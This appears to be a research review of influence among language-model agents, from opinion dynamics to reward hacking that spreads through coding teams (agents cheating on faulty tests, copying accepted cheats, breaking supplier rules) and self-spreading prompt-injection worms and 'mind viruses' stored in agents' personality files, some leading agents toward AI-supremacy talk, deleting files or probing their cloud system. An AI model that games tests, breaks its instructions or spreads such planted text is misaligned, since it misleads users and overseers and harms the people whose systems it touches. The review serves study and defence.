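DeGroot's model failed to predict the final opinion in the discussions of bitcoin and veganism, but in a separate test, five copies of DeepSeek V3 followed it almost exactly. The agents may have had less of a default opinion on the unfamiliar subject, but the prompt also told them to combine others' messages with their previous opinions, which is close to telling them to average. He et al. found that mixed groups reached consensus more slowly than groups of identical agents.

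Newer models may barely change each other's opinions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three models discussed 50 political and social questions with no correct answer. Some committees consisted of copies of one model, some combined three GPT-5.6 models, and some combined GPT-5.6 Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from other families. Each member first answered alone, then debated under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

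The instructions had a large effect on what the models told each other. Members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, depending on the committee, but in only 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Under hostile instructions, mixed committees disagreed more openly than those made up of a single model. In two-member debates, 44% of replies leaned towards disagreement when the members were different models, compared with 12% when they were the same model.

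But these differences hardly affected the members' answers. In two-member debates, members switched options in about 4% to 5% of turns, with little difference between mixed and identical pairs. In every type of committee, more than 92% of final answers matched the initial ones, perhaps partly because some members agreed from the start and had no reason to switch. When a member strongly agreed with a reply that criticised its position, it changed its answer in 55% of cases in mixed pairs and in all cases in identical pairs.

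An argument can also weaken a model's support for a position without changing its answer. Qian compared the effect of a peer's argument with that of neutral text of the same length. After the argument, Qwen's most likely rating of its own earlier statement fell from complete agreement to mostly agreeing in 46 of 55 cases, while Inkling's rarely changed.

When questions have correct answers, mixed groups show clearer influence, which mostly comes from the stronger model. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, found that the benefit of adding a different model was closely described by

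gain in accuracy ≈ constant × new model's advantage on the task × receiver's openness to it

The group's majority answer was never more accurate than the influential model had been at its best. When the researchers told that model to argue for wrong answers, the gain disappeared, and some groups did worse than groups of identical models.

An honest model from another family can also protect a group from an adversarial agent. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-70B agents gave up 31% of their initially correct answers when an adversarial agent from the same family took part. Adding an honest agent from a different family cut this to 6%. These studies measure the spread of correct and incorrect answers, so they don't show that a model's stance on a disputed question would spread the same way.

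### Influence or prior bias

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, estimated how much of the change in agents' opinions came from the other agent and how much from the model's own biases. Two copies of a model received opinions on a scale from −2 to 2, then argued for five rounds. The study covered six models and 12 subjects, including climate change, free will and whether pizza is better than sushi. After each round, the researchers measured each agent's opinion and fitted an equation to the changes:

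expected change = a × (other agent's opinion − own opinion) + b × (model's default − own opinion) + c × (2 − own opinion) + d × (first speaker's opening opinion − own opinion)

The first term is the influence of the other agent. The second is topic bias, a pull toward the model's default opinion on the subject. The third is agreement bias, a tendency to agree with any statement. The last is anchoring, which applies only to the agent that speaks second. The equation also lets each effect fade over the conversation.

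To separate topic bias from agreement bias, the researchers asked about each statement and its negation. A model biased toward pizza over sushi should agree with one version and disagree with the other, while a model biased toward agreement will accept both.

Topic bias explained more of the opinion changes than any other single factor in all six models. The influence of the other agent usually came second, although its estimated effect tended to exceed topic bias in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable models. These two also changed their opinions least, so the other agent's influence was a larger share of a smaller total change. Agreement bias was about as strong as the other two effects in Llama and slightly reversed in Qwen. Anchoring had little predictive power. Opinions mostly settled within one or two rounds.

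Agreement bias can easily be mistaken for persuasion. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had groups of 140 agents argue in pairs about the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same after all its parts are replaced. When asked whether it was the same ship, the groups came to agree that it was. They also came to agree that it was a different ship when the question was put that way. If the arguments had decided the matter, the groups should have said yes to one question and no to the other.

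Brockers and colleagues also changed a model's default directly by fine-tuning five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, each on messages with a different level of agreement. The opinions the agents moved towards shifted in the same direction as the training. This is good evidence that the default comes from the weights.

Prior bias therefore probably explains where many of these discussions end up, especially when every agent runs on the same model. But it can't explain why De Marzo and colleagues' groups settled on opinions that their model disfavoured, or why fixed agents shifted a group's opinions on AI regulation when those opinions would otherwise not have changed. In both cases, the researchers changed what the agents saw but not the model, so the difference must come from influence.

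That influence can last in a group even though no agent has adopted a new value. De Marzo and colleagues' groups stayed trapped because each agent kept seeing the others' votes. Without those votes, an agent would have had only its own bias to guide its choice.

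## Rule-breaking that agents copy from each other

The agents in those simulations changed the opinions they expressed. Agents that write code together can also copy each other's conduct, including conduct their instructions forbid. The best-studied case is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on it, involving 20,111 agents (counting an agent again for each round it worked). About four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

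### A test that correct code fails

The programming problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark in which one of the visible tests requires a wrong answer, so a correct program fails it. Vaid told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could pass the faulty test only by cheating, but they could honestly submit code that failed that one test or report the fault.

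When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was empty, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. Vaid traced most of this cheating to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who weren't given it.

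Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates how much agents copy cheating from each other, because they were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, and agents working on those would be more likely both to find a cheat in the record and to cheat without seeing one.

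In later experiments, Vaid avoided this difficulty by planting cheats in the record. The table shows how many agents cheated for each number of accepted cheats they could see.

| Model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example produced most of the effect in all three models. For Luna, one example raised cheating by 52 percentage points, which is a better estimate of contagion than the 90-point difference between 4% and 94%.

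### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may take the accepted label as permission, since it shows what the team and its grader tolerate. Or they may learn a method from the record, since the teammate's code passes the faulty test and no correct solution does. The difference matters because changing the label on a cheat would remove the permission but leave the method visible. Social psychologists make a similar distinction between normative influence, which comes from wanting to be accepted by a group, and informational influence, which comes from wanting to be right. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) applies that distinction to language models.

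Several of Vaid's experiments with Luna added or removed one element at a time. The "acceptance sentence" in this table is the statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

| What the agents saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no acceptance sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Acceptance sentence only | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Cheat, with no label or sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
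| Cheat labelled accepted, no sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Cheat and sentence, no label | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Cheat, label and sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the acceptance sentence alone raised cheating to 44% without showing anyone how to cheat, so agents don't need to copy a method. A cheat with no label or acceptance sentence raised it to 64%, so they don't need a sign that the grader approved either. Neither row fully isolates one cause, because the sentence may have worked as a statement of the goal, and an unlabelled cheat still shows what a teammate was willing to do.

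The label "accepted" is also ambiguous, since it means both that the grader approved the code and that the code works. Vaid's audit experiment separates these meanings better. When agents saw the accepted cheat followed by a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The cheat had still passed the tests, so the drop must come from the disapproval, the penalty or both. The 68% is still well above the 44% of agents who cheated after seeing the acceptance sentence alone.

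In another edit, a note above the code identified the visible test as faulty. Copying fell from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95% to 81% in Luna. Neither explanation clearly predicts this result. Some agents may have taken the test as the better guide to what the user wanted, in which case they copied partly because they misunderstood the task.

Agents often wrote that they copied a cheat because it had been accepted, but written reasoning can leave out the real cause. So Vaid searched the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for a pattern that marks cheating as permitted. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is being told that cheating is allowed, the cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49 and the unlabelled one 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so this is weak evidence that the label made a difference.

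Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested whether teammates influence an agent's cheating when there is no code to copy. They put 1,260 agents in teams of three and gave each member a different problem with a faulty test, so that nobody could copy a solution. A scripted fourth teammate then either posted that it had cheated and that everyone did, posted that it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, or posted nothing. Across seven models, 66.2% of agents cheated when the teammate admitted cheating, 55.7% when it said it had reported the test, and 62.9% when it posted nothing.

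These averages understate the effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro, because several of the other models cheated almost always or never. DeepSeek cheated in 78% of cases with a silent teammate, 98% after the confession and 45% after the honest message. Most of its agents evidently knew how to cheat already, so the messages must have worked mainly by changing what seemed acceptable. The confession also gave agents a justification. After reading it, 13.7% of the agents that cheated called cheating normal in their own words, and some called it "the team norm" based on that one message. When the teammate was silent, 3.4% of those that cheated called it normal.

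Agents cheated much more often in Ozer and colleagues' study than Vaid's lone agents did, and the instructions are a likely reason. The researchers told agents that three earlier attempts had failed and that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They prohibited editing the test file but did not expressly prohibit writing code to fit a test.

Permission can also be studied in tasks that agents can do without being shown how, such as picking a cheaper supplier. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 12 models chose a supplier of printer toner under a regulation on certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. In one set-up, the prompt mentioned a small fine that was unlikely to be imposed. Adding news that a peer had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer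 had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two models. A peer's fine is also evidence about enforcement, so the agents may have been responding to the risk rather than to a norm. The same applies to the penalty in Vaid's audit line.

Permission from a manager had a stronger effect. When a manager gave the agent a free choice of supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. Adding a mild penalty could also lower compliance, as if the fine were the price of permission to break the rule. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a firmly worded rule that mentioned no fine, but obeyed it only 34% of the time when the prompt added a small, unlikely one. Even without a peer or manager, the urgency of a deadline cut compliance to 9% or less in every model in one version of the task. The agents usually knew about the rule, since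 they mentioned it in 96% of violations.

### How far a cheat can travel

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether one cheat could spread through a large organisation. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest.

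The planted cheater had six neighbours, but about 21 of the 191 ordinary agents in a network (11%) cheated, so it can't have directly influenced them all. Some may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated when the record showed six honest failures, and none did when the record was empty. Vaid controlled how the planted agents behaved but not which of the others cheated, so circumstances that neighbours shared could also explain part of the gap between 44% and 2%.

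In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a cheat passes from one problem to another. They trained small open models with a flawed grader until the models learned to fool it, then showed these models' submissions to other models working on different problems. Vaid reports that *When Verification Becomes a Training Signal*, a workshop paper by Muralimohan and colleagues, also began by inducing one agent to cheat. Vaid's own teams of standard models cheated without such preparation.

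Hu and colleagues also ran chains in which each model saw only passing submissions from the one before. Over the full set of problems, honest solutions usually diluted the cheats. On hard problems, which the models seldom solved honestly, the cheats often persisted and sometimes multiplied. The researchers explain this with a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease:

R = k × θ / u

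Here k is the number of submissions each model sees, θ is its chance of cheating when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is its chance of solving the problem when none is. If cheats are a small share x of the submissions, a model has about a kx chance of seeing one and a kxθ chance of producing another. Its chance of producing an honest solution is about u, so cheats make up roughly kxθ/u of the next set of passing submissions. Their share is therefore multiplied by about R = kθ/u each round, and they spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below. With invented values of 5 for k and 0.08 for θ, R is 0.5 when models solve 80% of problems and 2 when they solve 20%.

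In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro working on hard problems, the estimated R was above 1 when the shared code included comments justifying the cheat. These comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain. In the rewriting chains described earlier, a sender's slant usually faded with each step, but here the models added reasons to think the cheat was allowed, which the original cheat had lacked.

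A cheat can also spread through plain language. When one of the cheating models planned the work and revised its plans after each attempt, the coding models cheated on between 2% and 41% of problems. With an honest planner, none cheated on more than about 1%.

### Rejections and warnings as remedies

Cheats can spread without permission, so rejecting them is not enough to stop them. Vaid tested this with an AI reviewer that read the code instead of relying on the faulty test. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat in the record (34%) cheated. That is far below the rates for accepted cheats but far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, which none of the 17 experiments tried.

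Warnings from honest agents worked well when the cheat had no label. In one experiment, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. In another, 61 of 80 agents cheated when the record contained one cheater and nobody warned them. One warning reduced the number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

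The warning was much less effective when the cheat was labelled as accepted. After the same warning, 82% of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled. Vaid concludes that a warning should reach the team before the system accepts the work. But the experiment varied the label, not the order of events, so an early warning followed by an acceptance might also fail. Adding an honest agent's note to the record beside an accepted cheat had almost no effect: 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. When GPT-4.1 was told that the record was for information only, its cheating rate fell only slightly, from 86% to 80%.

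Vaid uses these results to interpret Paglieri and colleagues' *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), in which agents reported a cheat to the rest of the group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. The warnings may have failed because they came after other agents had accepted the cheat, but the lack of tools could also explain the failure.

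Hu and colleagues tested code reviews done before delivery. Asking coding models to inspect their own work reduced cheating in every model, but most still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewing models blocked most cheats, although most reviewers let more through when they could see that the code had passed its tests. Reviewers that caught nearly every cheat also rejected some correct solutions.

Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams of agents that a human auditor would read the chat. This raised the share of agents that broke a rule against discussing their tasks from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of the posts that broke the rule pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have been trying to report it to the auditor.

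### Why the studies rank models differently

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Ozer and colleagues also found no cheating by Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5. After a teammate confessed, these two models told the user about it in 87% to 97% of their final reports, while no other model did so in more than 20%.

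Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Part of the explanation is that models change a lot between versions. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave 44 model versions impossible problems to solve alone. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 70% of attempts, Opus 5 in 2% and Opus 5.5 in none. They did not test Opus 4.7, but it probably resembles the versions before this drop.

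The first two columns below are from Hu and colleagues' experiment with ten submissions from one of the cheating models. The second column covers only problems where the first attempt had failed. The last column shows how often the models cheated alone.

| Model | Copied at first attempt | Copied after failing | Cheated alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% | 2% |
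| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 37% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 cheated every time it faced an impossible problem alone, so its low rate of copying is clearly not a sign of general honesty. Hu and colleagues' problems had correct solutions, and GPT-5.5 began to copy only after its own attempts had failed. The cheat in the table looked like ordinary test configuration, but when the other cheating model supplied a cruder one that looked out of place, Opus 4.7 copied it only 19% of the time. Low copying can also mean that a model did not recognise the cheat or could not reproduce it, though this hardly applies to Opus 5.5, which identified the fault each time.

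A model can also seem unaffected by its peers because it has already chosen what to do. In Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time, whatever its teammate posted. It never read the messages, and in 86% of cases its code passed the faulty test on the first run.

Solo tests predict group behaviour poorly. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely cheated alone but nearly always did after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, did not cheat in any of its 60 solo attempts, but none of these studies tested it with a cheating teammate.

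### Whether the agents' values changed

If an agent has adopted a value, that value should affect its behavior on new tasks and persist after the text that prompted it is removed. Vaid tested the first condition by giving agents a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The cheating carried over to a new task, but the first problem and the agent's own response to it were still in context, so the experiment did not test the second condition.

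Vaid then had a fresh agent take over with only the first agent's written notes. Of these fresh agents, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. With 168 agents in each group, this difference could easily be chance. Similarly, Choi and colleagues found that most of the imitation disappeared when summaries replaced a full record. The influence seems to have been in the text of the conversation, and little of it passed into the notes.

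In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated. This shows that contagion depends heavily on the task, since a planted cheater that spread its method on one problem had no success on another. The result doesn't test whether the agents that cheated on the first problem changed their values, because each agent worked on only one problem.

The weights were fixed, so no agent could have carried a new disposition into a fresh conversation. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise describes the spread of prohibited behaviour as a change in the state of agents' sessions that requires neither a change in weights nor lasting misalignment. It distinguishes the first violation from its spread and from recovery, when an agent recognises what it is doing and stops. But a group can keep cheating as long as new agents read the same record. Vaid leaves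 open whether the effect would last if accepted cheats were used as training data.

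## Instructions and ideas built to spread from agent to agent

Some texts spread because they contain instructions to pass them on, unlike the cheats in those coding experiments, which spread because they helped agents pass a test. An agent that complies sends the text to other agents, which can forward it in turn, so one planted message can reach agents that its author never had access to. Some of these texts are prompt injections that include an instruction to copy them. Others promote a belief and include a request to spread it.

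### A cycle with four steps

A text spreads between agents in four steps. An agent reads it, adopts it by following its instructions or taking up its idea, stores it somewhere that outlasts the conversation, and later passes on a version that works on the next reader. If each step succeeded 80% of the time (an invented figure), the whole cycle would succeed 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time, and five cycles in a row about 1% of the time. Fooling one agent is therefore much easier than starting a long chain, but a text that reaches several agents in each cycle can survive many failures.

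Storage matters because software often clears an agent's context between sessions and keeps only its files. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal agents, loads certain files into the system prompt at the start of every session. One file describes the agent's personality and another its working rules. If an agent copies a stranger's message into one of these files, the message has much the same standing as the owner's instructions.

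### Demonstrations from 2024

An early example was Morris II, an email worm by Stav Cohen and colleagues. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), it spread between assistants that automatically index incoming mail and retrieve old messages when they write new ones. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits it with showing that this kind of spread is feasible. In *Agent Smith*, Xiangming Gu and colleagues used an image designed to make models ignore their safety training. As *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* recounts, they put the image in one simulated agent's memory, and it spread as agents interacted in pairs. The Morris II and *Agent Smith* papers first appeared in 2024, so the models they used are long out of date.

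In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested whether a text containing instructions to copy it could spread along a line of agents with different jobs, such as reading, summarising and editing. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now obsolete. The researchers put the text in a document that the first agent had to read. The control text contained instructions for the first agent to give the second an order, but none for further copying. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, the control rarely got past the second agent, while the self-copying text could go further.

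The attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o, although it was the more capable model. It was better at recognising them, but when it complied, it copied the text more accurately and carried out the instructions more reliably.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance rating from GPT-4o. The infectious text was rated 1.94 out of 10 and died out after three turns. When Lee and Tiwari changed the text to manipulate the rating, it scored 10 and reached every agent, in 4.7 turns with 10 agents and about 10.7 with 50. They conclude that the spread is more efficient in larger groups, but a similar pattern would appear if the number of infected agents simply kept doubling, since reaching 50 agents takes only two or three more doublings than reaching 10.

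Their proposed defence, LLM tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiver can tell it did not come from the user. On its own, tagging reduced the success rate by only 5%. Gong and colleagues later found that labelling a message as unverified also barely changed how often receivers adopted its errors. But tagging worked well when combined with other measures. Marking agents' text with a special symbol let 76% of attacks through, and adding tagging stopped them all. Tagging combined with an instruction never to modify the user's request let 3% through. The researchers wrote these attacks by hand and caution that automatically generated ones might get past the defences.

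### Attacks on newer assistants

Zhang and colleagues attacked unmodified OpenClaw agents in a closed test network. They tried to use a single message to make an agent write the message's text into its file of working rules, act on it at every restart and send it to other agents in its chat channels. Across five models and 2,250 trials, 63% of attacks succeeded, and the text travelled up to five hops. The success rate was 82% when the text arrived as an add-on package from a public marketplace. When agents had to write the text out themselves, chains weakened mainly because the wording degraded. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which restricts what an agent can do on its computer, stopped the attack completely, but users have to switch it on.

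*Share-Borne AI Virus* studied assistants that each work for one person, have a private memory, and are linked only by the files that people exchange and ask their assistants to read. In the main version of the attack, an assistant that has adopted the attacker's text sends every file it writes to the attacker's server, which inserts a fresh copy of it. The assistant therefore has to remember only the goal and a short instruction, and paraphrasing does less damage. The goals ranged from recording that the user prefers a certain soft drink to repeatedly running software chosen by the attacker.

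The table shows the results for 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, each of which started with one contaminated file.

| Model | Assistants that stored the goal | Runs reaching a second hop | Runs reaching a fourth hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

Assistants that read a contaminated file usually adopted its goal, from 69% of the time for Luna to 100% for DeepSeek. The attack failed more often at the writing step, because assistants often left the goal or the instruction out of their new files. In groups of 30 assistants with three contaminated files, the attack reached 60% to 80% of Luna assistants and at least 90% of those running GPT-OSS or DeepSeek. One file in a DeepSeek group kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory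 would not end such an outbreak, because the next contaminated file it read could infect it again.

Each simulation used a single model and a text that the researchers had developed for that model in advance. Luna's text took 4,002 test jobs to develop, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. How resistant a model seems thus depends partly on how hard someone has tried to break it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built to find such weaknesses. OpenAI's earlier models were highly vulnerable to this attacker. The company trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks, and the model became highly resistant to them. Luna is a GPT-5.6 model, so training against one attacker did not protect it from a text that others developed later.

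### Ideologies in a team of coding agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether an idea can spread because agents accept it. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. Each agent had to adopt the idea and share it in ordinary messages, whereas in earlier attacks such as the email worm, the memory system did the copying.

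The researchers tested four ideologies. Two were mostly benign, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems. The harmful ones were the supremacy of AI over humans and world dominance by a single country (China, Germany or the United States, depending on the version). To find texts that spread well, the researchers had a language model rewrite a pool of candidates over several generations and kept the most successful ones.

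In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared software project. They took tasks from a queue, had access to the same files and could message each other. One agent's system prompt contained the ideology and instructions to spread it. That agent could only send messages. After 30 turns, the software warned the other agents that it was about to erase their context and gave them a last chance to write in their memory files.

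A judging model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. In the whale experiment, a file that used the ocean only as a metaphor scored 0, and one that only retold the sender's story scored 1. To score 3, the agent had to adopt the cause as its own, for instance by proposing conservation measures. This scoring separates adoption from repetition better than comparing wording would. The messages were still in the agents' context when they wrote the files, so the scores do not show that the agents had acquired a lasting value.

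The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Concern for AI welfare spread much more widely, with the exception of DeepSeek, apparently because it failed to write to its memory file.

Harmful content spreads less well partly because a model has to act against its safety training to adopt a harmful ideology. The experiment's design also contributed to the gap. The researchers developed the benign texts on both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, but developed the harmful ones only on Gemini because every attempt on Haiku failed. The harmful texts were therefore better suited to Gemini than to the models that resisted them.

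Agents that adopted these ideas also behaved differently. Haiku agents that adopted the whale cause planned software to translate whale calls and said they wanted to contact researchers, though they had no email. In the Gemini teams, agents that adopted AI supremacy dropped their coding tasks and wrote scripts to keep the message in place. They often discussed converting or "purging" teammates that had not joined. The most serious step was probing the cloud system they ran on, which happened in 1 of 20 trials.

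Adoption also depended on the shape of the network. It was low when the first agent could message only one teammate, which then had to persuade the rest. But the researchers had developed the texts in teams where the first agent could message everyone, so the texts had not been selected for their ability to spread through an intermediary.

### Chains of agents that forget each meeting

In the second experiment, agents met in pairs for ten turns each, and then the software erased the conversation. An agent could carry the idea to its next meeting only in its files. One of these was a personality file like OpenClaw's, which the software loaded into the system prompt and the agent could edit. Agents that had adopted the text then met agents that had never seen it.

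Papadopoulos and colleagues also used this set-up to test four texts meant to make agents take an action instead of adopting a belief. The texts contained instructions to advertise a cryptocurrency in a file, secretly alter a programming tool, delete a user's files or run an unknown installation script. All four spread among both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, at rates that stayed mostly constant after the second hop. The next table shows how much their spread depended on where the sender had stored the text.

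| Where the sender stored the text | Share of senders | Spread to the receiver | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Senders that had stored the text in another file often overlooked or dismissed it in their next session because it was no longer in their system prompt.

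Sonnet 4.6 was also immune to these texts. When the researchers put one in the first agent's personality file, the agent removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, although it had not adopted AI supremacy in the coding team. The requests in the action texts came with innocent-sounding reasons, such as tidying up a shared computer, and a model that rejects an openly harmful idea may still accept a harmful request presented this way.

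An agent's existing instructions also affected how easily it was infected. Agents with nothing to do or an empty personality file were the easiest to infect. Giving agents coding tasks reduced infections, but mainly by distracting senders from passing the text on. Agents with detailed personalities could still be infected, and one playing a pirate accepted the text in character. When the prompt said that agents were meeting through a social network, they trusted messages less and infections fell substantially.

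### A short warning

The most effective protection was a paragraph added to the personality file. It warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and told the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. With this warning, the action texts stopped spreading. Many of the warned agents also persuaded the sender to delete the text from its own file.

The researchers then tried to develop texts that could get past the warning. They tested more than 150 over 15 generations, and none spread beyond one hop. They present only one as able to spread a single hop, and it succeeded about 5% of the time. They ran this search only on Haiku 4.5 and with action texts, so it is less certain that the warning would hold for other models or for ideologies.

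Papadopoulos and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the warning works. The texts that spread well all contained an open request to be passed on, which is what the warning describes. A text without this request would be harder to recognise but would usually stop spreading. The warning might not help against influences that involve no request, such as a bias that spreads through seemingly unrelated words.

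Vaid's experiments suggest another limit to warnings, which worked much less well against cheats labelled as accepted. The texts in *Mind Viruses* carried no comparable endorsement, so a warned agent had no signal competing with the warning. Suspicion of relayed requests could also hinder legitimate cooperation.

### When the idea dissolves but the text keeps spreading

The researchers tested whether an ideology survived a chain by asking the agents at each hop questions that might reveal it. In one question, a user wanted advice on shutting down some outdated AI agents. A judging model scored the answers from 0 (no sign of the ideology) to 2 (a clear sign).

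Many texts kept spreading after they had lost most of their ideology. One began as an argument for the rights of AI systems and ended as a custom of treating each new agent as real and recording the meeting. Another began as a claim that agents depend on American technology and therefore on American leadership. After being passed on several times, it contained only the claim that agents depend on the kind of computer and operating system they run on. A text about AI supremacy turned into a promise to maintain a set of rules until humans gave further instructions.

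Some of this resembles the drift in neutral rewriting, since each agent restated the idea in its own words and often made it more acceptable to itself. The default personality file also affected the result, because agents often merged its advice to be helpful with the ideology. Ideologies survived better when the text included an instruction to copy it word for word.

The design of the chain helps explain why the request to spread outlasted the ideology. An agent went on to the next hop if its files contained something it was likely to pass on, even if the original idea was gone, so the chain removed only versions that had stopped spreading. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, by contrast, assistants often kept the attacker's goal but lost the instructions needed to spread it. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 98% of assistants stored the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to spread it further.

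The texts in *Mind Viruses* also had a peculiar vocabulary of resonance, echoes, nodes and persistence, even when the subject was whales or national power. This vocabulary came mostly from the models that wrote the texts, since most models used it when asked to write a self-spreading text, before any selection. Removing it made the harmful ideologies less effective on average, but some texts spread well without it.

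### How many meetings an outbreak needs

Suppose an infected agent, meaning one that has adopted the text, meets n agents that have not, and infects each with probability p. The average number of new infections it causes is

R = n × p

As with the copied cheats, growth needs an R above 1, so n has to be greater than 1/p. Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate their chain with an infection rate of about 16%. At that rate, six meetings per infected agent are too few (R = 0.96) and seven are enough (R = 1.12). For senders that kept an action text in their personality file, the measured rate was 55%, so two meetings would be enough.

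If a share w of the agents have a warning that makes them immune, R falls to n × p × (1 − w). With seven meetings and a rate of 55%, R would be 3.85 without warnings, and about three-quarters of the agents would need a warning to bring it below 1. Warned agents also tend to cure others, which this calculation leaves out and which would lower the number needed. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, misconduct takes over a group when it spreads faster than agents correct themselves or someone isolates them.

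The same study had models continue another agent's record in which harmful work was already under way. The models carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. A population of agents could therefore have a high p even if its members hardly ever misbehave unprompted and so rarely start an outbreak. But the experiment covered a single handoff and did not produce a chain reaction.

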